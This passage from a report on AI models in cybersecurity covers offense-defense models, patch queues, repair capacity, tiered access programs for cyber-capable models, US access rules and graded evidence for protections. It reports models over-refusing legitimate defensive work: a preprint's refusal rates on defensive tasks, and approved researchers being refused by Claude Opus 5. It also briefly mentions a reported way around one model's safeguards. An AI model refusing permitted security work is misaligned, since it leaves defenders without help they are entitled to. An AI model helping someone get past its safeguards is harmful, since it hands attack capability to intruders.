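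That protection lasts only while the search method stays the same. GPT-6 Cyber exploited far more kernel flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol did in the same harness, so a flaw that was hard for one model to find and exploit can be easy for the next. An attacker who gets a new model before the defender does will again have easy flaws to find.

Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects agents to clear out the obvious flaws first, leaving subtle ones that take more computing to find. Defenders can split the cost of that computing by sharing their findings, and attackers can spread it over many victims. He is more optimistic about new software, because developers could use agents to remove the easily found flaws before release. A lot of older software, including that in many internet-connected devices, has no security team to update it, so its flaws would remain after agents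 found them.

### When both sides invest more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe asked who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more in the same conflict. In their model of attacks through software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

In a simplified model, a program has 10 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*).

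| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

As both sides get better at searching, the attacker at first mostly gains flaws that the defender has missed. Later, the defender misses so few that the attacker has little left to find. If there are many flaws, though, the defender has to come much closer to finding them all. With 1,000 flaws and a 99% chance for each side of finding any given one, the attacker would still find about 10 that the defender had missed.

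The assumption that defenders repair every flaw they find matters even more. If they repair only a share *r*, the chance that an attacker can use a given flaw becomes *p*(1 − *rp*), which peaks at *p* = 1/(2*r*). When *r* is below one half, the peak lies above *p* = 100%, so more searching by both sides always helps the attacker.

Maintainers have fixed well under half of the reports that finders send in bulk, which would put much open-source software on the attackers' side of that threshold. The comparison is rough, because maintainers may fix the dangerous flaws first and they fix a much larger share of curated reports. Defenders can also search code before releasing it, when attackers have not yet had access to it. But by this calculation, finding more flaws does not by itself move a conflict to the stage that favours defence.

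### A queue of flaws waiting for repair

None of these calculations includes time, which matters when attackers can build an exploit in hours. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat flaws as jobs in a queue. New flaws appear at a steady average rate. The defender discovers each one after some delay, and it then waits its turn for repair. Meanwhile, some attackers find the flaw independently, and each active attacker draws in others before exploiting the flaw and leaving.

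The researchers calculate how many times attackers exploit an average flaw before the defender patches it. Three rates decide whether that number has a limit:

- **Attacker growth** is the rate at which each active attacker attracts another, minus the rate at which each one exploits the flaw and leaves.
- **Discovery** is the rate at which the defender finds an existing flaw.
- **Effective patching** is the rate at which the defender can repair flaws, minus the rate at which new ones appear.

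The expected number of exploits is finite only if the attacker growth rate is lower than both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. In the model's example, AI then doubles the capability of both attackers and defenders.

| Rate per unit of time | Before | After both sides double |
|---|---|---|
| Each attacker attracts others | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Each attacker exploits the flaw and leaves | 0.25 | 0.25 |
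| **Attacker growth** | **0.15** | **0.55** |
| **Discovery** | **0.25** | **0.50** |
| Patching | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| New flaws | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Effective patching** | **0.20** | **1.20** |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | No limit |

Doubling raises the three rates by different amounts because two of them are differences. Attacker growth rises almost fourfold and effective patching sixfold, while discovery only doubles. Attacker growth therefore overtakes discovery, even though the average flaw now lasts less than three units of time, down from nine.

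The average has no limit because a few rare flaws stay hidden for a long time. After 20 units of time, the defender has found all but about one flaw in 22,000, but an attacker growth rate of 0.55 would have multiplied the attackers on that remaining flaw by about 60,000. Attackers multiply faster than the number of undiscovered flaws falls, so the flaws that stay hidden longest keep adding to the average.

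The example's result depends on which rates stay fixed. Cosandal and colleagues held the rates of new flaws and exploitation constant to isolate the other effects. If agents also doubled the rate at which attackers exploit a flaw and leave, attacker growth would be 0.30 and the same formula would give about 7 expected exploits, far fewer than the original 34. If the rate of new flaws doubled as well, every process would run twice as fast and the expected number would again be 34. Equal gains can therefore raise, lower or not change the expected number of exploits, depending on which activities AI speeds up.

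Cosandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total of discovery and patching, the defender does best when discovery equals effective patching. In the doubled example, both would be 0.85, safely above attacker growth, and the expected number of exploits would be about 4 instead of growing without limit. Real organisations cannot convert patching effort into discovery one for one, but the result is a good argument for spending on whichever is slower.

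Some of the model's assumptions are hard to justify. The model assumes that the defender's speed doesn't depend on the number of attackers, but software makers often learn of a flaw because people are exploiting it, as Schneier pointed out in 2014. A flaw with 60,000 attackers would not stay hidden. In another version of the model, attackers lose interest over time. Their number cannot grow forever, so the expected number of exploits always has a limit.

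Other assumptions make the model too favorable to defenders. It treats a flaw as gone once the patch is complete, although many attacks on n-days come later. It also assumes a steady state. Agents are now uncovering flaws that built up over decades, so reports can arrive much faster than new flaws appear, and the queue can grow even where the long-run rates look safe.

### Repair capacity as the limit

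In the doubled example, defenders patch quickly enough but discover flaws too slowly. Pesoli and colleagues argue that real defenders have the opposite problem. They use "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws, and divide the cost of a search into five parts:

total cost = finding candidates + validating them + proving their impact + preparing repairs + review and release

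Language models have made it much easier to find possible flaws. The rest of the work still needs people, and once finding is easy, their capacity limits how many flaws get fixed. If maintainers can repair 40 flaws a month, raising confirmed reports from 100 to 200 a month produces no extra repairs and makes the backlog grow by 160 a month instead of 60.

Pesoli and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's search of Firefox with Opus 4.6, in which Mozilla's staff had to read about five reports for each one they accepted as a vulnerability. If checking a report takes between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000. They assume that running the model cost $5,000 to $20,000, so checking would cost at least as much. They stress that these figures are illustrative, since neither company published its costs. The reports that Mozilla didn't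 accept as vulnerabilities still described real bugs, so checking them was not wasted.

The growing number of unfixed reports from Anthropic supports the argument, as does Stenberg's account of curl. Firefox shows that the limit can be raised. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, and credits Mythos Preview with identifying 271 bugs for Firefox 150. It had connected the model to its existing systems for testing, tracking bugs and releasing fixes, and it employed staff to run them. A volunteer project has neither. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want companies that search open-source code to pay for validation and repair before they report anything, and to judge themselves by accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time. All three authors have ties to security companies, which could profit from selling that work, but Stenberg, who maintains curl, asks for something similar.

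Finding more flaws may help even when repair capacity is fixed. Maintainers who can fix 40 flaws a month do better by choosing the worst 40 from 500 than by fixing whatever 40 they happen to know about. This works only if someone can rank the findings without much effort. Agents cannot yet do this reliably for every project, as curl's experience with Anthropic's scanner showed.

Agents may also ease the shortage by writing and testing more of the patches. If they do, the next limit is likely to be installing them, which Pesoli and colleagues leave out of their costs.

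## Access limits and other protections

Defenders need time to fix flaws and install patches, and AI companies have tried to give them that time by letting them use the most capable models first. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programs, and both changed them several times in 2026.

### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its access scheme, Project Glasswing, on the same day in April 2026. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received the model, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated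 that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

In October Anthropic began moving these partners into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. All three include Mythos models, but with different safeguards. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

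| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Security teams, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and individual researchers | Penetration-testing firms and organisations' own attack-testing teams | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
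| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

People outside the program can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, look for flaws in their own software and patch known problems. The company's filters may interrupt them if they try to analyse malware or test whether an exploit works. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Members need separate approval to do security work for customers, and most must let Anthropic keep records of their use to check for misuse.

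An individual can apply for Defense Access with a paid subscription, photo identification and a description of their security work. A lone researcher can therefore get a Mythos model within days, whereas in April only about 50 organisations could. Anthropic has largely moved from choosing partners to verifying applicants, though it still turns some away. Its grounds for caution include work that is not mainly defensive, a risk that someone could compel an organisation to share its access, and customers that are mostly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies.

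OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership arrangement for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Members may not use it to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*). In April the company added tiers, with stricter identity checks for the more powerful tools. The top tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on sensitive security work (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)).

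OpenAI has been more selective with some later models. It initially offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. In August it reorganised access under a programme called Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier that also covers offensive work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

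A company can also give defenders a model's results without letting them instruct the model. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this carries much less risk than direct access, because customers cannot tell the model to write an exploit. The argument is good when the results are patches or security alerts, but weaker when they are lists of unknown flaws, which are also useful to attackers. The scans are meant for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program and present it as their own.

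### The head start

Carlini and colleagues give the main argument for releasing a model to defenders first. They expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did, but think attackers could benefit first if companies release models carelessly. Early access can let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

For a particular flaw, the head start works if

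time to find + time to fix + time to install < delay before attackers have a comparable model

Suppose the delay is four months (about 120 days) and a defender finds a flaw on the first day. Vendors in the Zero Day Initiative have typically taken 96 to 119 days to release a fix, which would leave one to 24 days to install it. Large organisations can need more than six months to install a fix. Chrome's team, by contrast, has fixed flaws credited to AI in a median of 16 to 26 days, which would leave more than three months for updates to reach users.

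Early access therefore helps most at well-staffed companies that can search their own code and update their customers' machines automatically. It helps volunteer projects much less, because their maintainers have not had time to fix most of the flaws Anthropic has reported. Lbath and colleagues suggest that organisations with early access search their most exposed code first, which makes sense if they cannot repair everything in time.

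Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. This shows the model was productive, but a head start's success depends on how many fixes users have installed. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Its newest fund offers $35 million in free model use to organisations that repair open-source software or automate scanning and patching.

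Each new model gives defenders another head start, because it can find flaws that earlier models missed. If attackers always stay four months behind, defenders have four months to fix each new batch of flaws. Defenders can keep this advantage indefinitely, but only if they fix each batch before the next one arrives.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies or monitor what people do with them. The time it takes such a model to match a restricted one therefore limits how long the head start can last. Lbath and colleagues collected several estimates of this delay:

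| Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|
| Release of GLM 5.3 after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview | 4 months |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's assessment of GLM 5.3 against the best US models | About 4 months |
| Estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months, with a range of 5.4 to 10 |
| First documented discovery and validation of real flaws without human intervention, with most results correct | About 10 months |
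| The same at an expert's level of precision | About a year |

The last two figures are upper limits, because an open-weight model may have been able to do the work for months before anyone published an example. The shorter estimates depend on the tasks chosen for comparison.

Anthropic's own tests give some support to the four-month figure for GLM 5.3. GLM 5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. If both models made 410 attempts, chance could easily explain the two-point gap, and the true difference could plausibly range from a seven-point lead for Mythos Preview to a three-point lead for GLM 5.3. The result is more credible because Anthropic had little commercial reason to show that a free model nearly matched one it had withheld.

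GLM 5.3 matched Mythos Preview on one set of tasks but may not match it on others. GLM 5.3 failed to build an attack on Chrome in Epoch AI's experiments, although Epoch AI did not give Mythos Preview the same task. By the time GLM 5.3 appeared, Anthropic also had a better restricted model, Mythos 5.

Attackers may not need to wait for an open-weight model. Bajaj and colleagues used publicly available models, including Claude Opus 4.6, to find about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, more than 20 of which have received CVE numbers. Building an exploit for one of these flaws was harder. Their agent tried for two days to get past one of the kernel's defences before a human expert found a way. Restricting the best models therefore probably delays exploitation more than discovery. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that this delay is also short.

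In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. At least one such model arrived in under three months. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restrictions delay the spread of these abilities only by months, and that defenders should assume attackers have these abilities. Even a short delay can still protect people who install patches before it ends.

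### Telling defenders from attackers

Someone might send a model the code of a booking program and ask for proof that a suspected flaw is real. The sender could be the program's owner, who wants proof before spending a week on a repair, or an intruder who wants to use it to break in. Both can send exactly the same words, so it's impossible to tell from the text which of them is asking.

Filters that check only the text block some legitimate work. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* gives the example of a researcher who has to reproduce a known vulnerability to patch it.

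*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a preprint, measured this problem on 2,390 tasks from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect networks from professional attackers. All the tasks were defensive, but models refused 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Models refused more often when users said they had permission, possibly because they treated the statement as suspicious. Such a statement is also poor evidence of permission, because an attacker can make the same claim.

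A simple calculation shows when a company should refuse such a request. Let *a* be the share of senders who are attackers, *H* the harm that refusing an attacker prevents, and *B* the benefit that a defender loses through a refusal. Refusing everyone does more good than harm if

*aH* > (1 − *a*)*B*

If one sender in 1,000 is an attacker, *H* must be more than 999 times *B*. If identity checks reduce the share of attackers to one in 100,000, *H* must be about 100,000 times *B*. Companies can therefore allow a request from a verified user and refuse the same request from anyone else.

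By the same calculation, refusals become harder to justify as open-weight models improve. An attacker who can get the same help elsewhere loses little from a refusal, so *H* falls. Defenders can switch models too, which lowers *B*, but a hospital or power company is usually less free than a criminal to adopt an unvetted model.

Identity checks do not stop a verified person from misusing their access or an outsider from stealing it. Anthropic requires members to use multi-factor authentication and replace access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will require stronger protections even in the lowest tier. Companies also have to monitor what members do over time, which is how Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign.

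Approved users can still be refused help with legitimate work. Claude Opus 5 often refused the approved researchers who tested it on Android apps, and Anthropic warns in its current guidance that members may find permitted work blocked while the company refines its filters. OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* likewise says that other safeguards still apply after approval, and members cannot extend their access to their own customers. A small business that relies on an outside security firm may therefore benefit less than a large company with its own security staff.

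### Government rules on access

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its more widely available counterpart, Fable 5. On 12 June it ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that uncovered a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find.

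Two weeks later, the government allowed some trusted US firms to use Mythos again (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It lifted the restriction entirely on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). For part of that period, defenders lost access to the models along with everyone else. Nationality was also a poor way to separate defenders from attackers, since many Glasswing partners were outside the United States and criminals can be American.

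The longer-lasting US policy is formally voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models.

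Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. Companies may feel unable to refuse. In late June, before the framework was ready, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) reports that the administration had pressured the company to do so. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

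According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also explicitly does not restrict open-weight models once developers have released them. It therefore cannot stop people from downloading a model such as GLM 5.3.

By early December 2026, the US government had no published, binding rule on who could use a cyber-capable model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes an interim rule the government issued in November on remote access to advanced chips and servers. That rule covers the computers people use to build and run models, but it is not a general rule on access to the models themselves.

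Older export rules cover software for breaking into computers. Happe and colleagues describe a 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, and a 2021 European Union regulation. Critics said both hindered ordinary research, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and running international bug bounties. After researchers and companies objected, the United States declined to adopt the Wassenaar change as first written, and the scope of the change became narrower. Governments that write rules for AI models will face the same difficulty, because people who repair software need many of the same tools as people who attack it.

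### Evidence for other protections

Some protections work regardless of which model an attacker has. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 measures, including limits on access to models. For each, they asked what the best study measured, whether it covered real, widely used software, who conducted it, and whether a second organisation or several years of data confirmed the result.

Evidence is strong if a measure improved security in widespread use and the result was independently confirmed. It is moderate if someone measured any effect on real software. In both cases, the evidence must not come only from a company that sells the protection or the model behind it. All other evidence is weak. The table gives the main examples.

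| Protection | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 |
| Removing unneeded code that attackers could reach | Moderate | Tailoring the Linux kernel to its task removed 50% to 85% of this code |
| Automatic updates | Moderate | Silent updates patched half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates |
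| Compartmentalization, which stops an intruder in one part of a system from reaching the rest | Moderate | After Chrome began isolating websites from one another, reports of flaws that crossed between them fell from 9 to 2 in six months |
| Intrusion detection with language models | Weak | A vendor reported that 80% of alerts were correct, but in another test a system missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts |
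| Access controls on models | Weak | Companies check identities, but nobody has measured the effect on misuse |

Growth in other kinds of flaw is unlikely, alone, to explain such a large fall in memory errors' share of Android flaws. Even if the number of other flaws had doubled, the number of memory errors would have had to fall by more than 80% to drop below a fifth of the total.

Memory-safe languages still leave important gaps. The strong evidence for them concerns new code, while agents are finding flaws in old programs written in other languages. Memory-safe languages also do not prevent logic errors, and programmers can switch off their protections where a program has to control hardware directly. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in cloud software was in code with these protections switched off.

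Compartmentalization gets a lower grade partly because its best result lacks confirmation from a second organisation or several years of data. The sample is also small, with reports falling from nine to two. It is still attractive because it can limit the damage from undiscovered flaws.

Installation can be slow even when updates are automatic. Silent updates saved two weeks, but half the machines were still vulnerable after almost four weeks, far longer than GLM 5.3 needed to build its Firefox attacks. In 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on preparing for a wave of patches. Lbath and colleagues recommend that organisations install updates by default and measure how long installation takes. For systems that can no longer receive updates, government guidance recommends isolation from other networks. This advice is sensible, but no measured results support it, and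 it receives a weak grade.

A weak grade means good evidence is missing, not that the protection has been shown to fail. Access controls may have stopped many attackers, but companies have not published figures that would show it. They could report how many applicants they reject, how often they catch verified users misusing a model, and how often rejected applicants are later linked to attacks that used other tools.

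Even the strong and moderate grades describe how protections work in general, because none of the underlying studies tested a protection against an attacker using a language model. The closest evidence comes from ExploitGym and from Mythos Preview's failed remote attacks on the Linux kernel. Both suggest that established defences remain useful against agents, although they are laboratory tests and newer models may do better.
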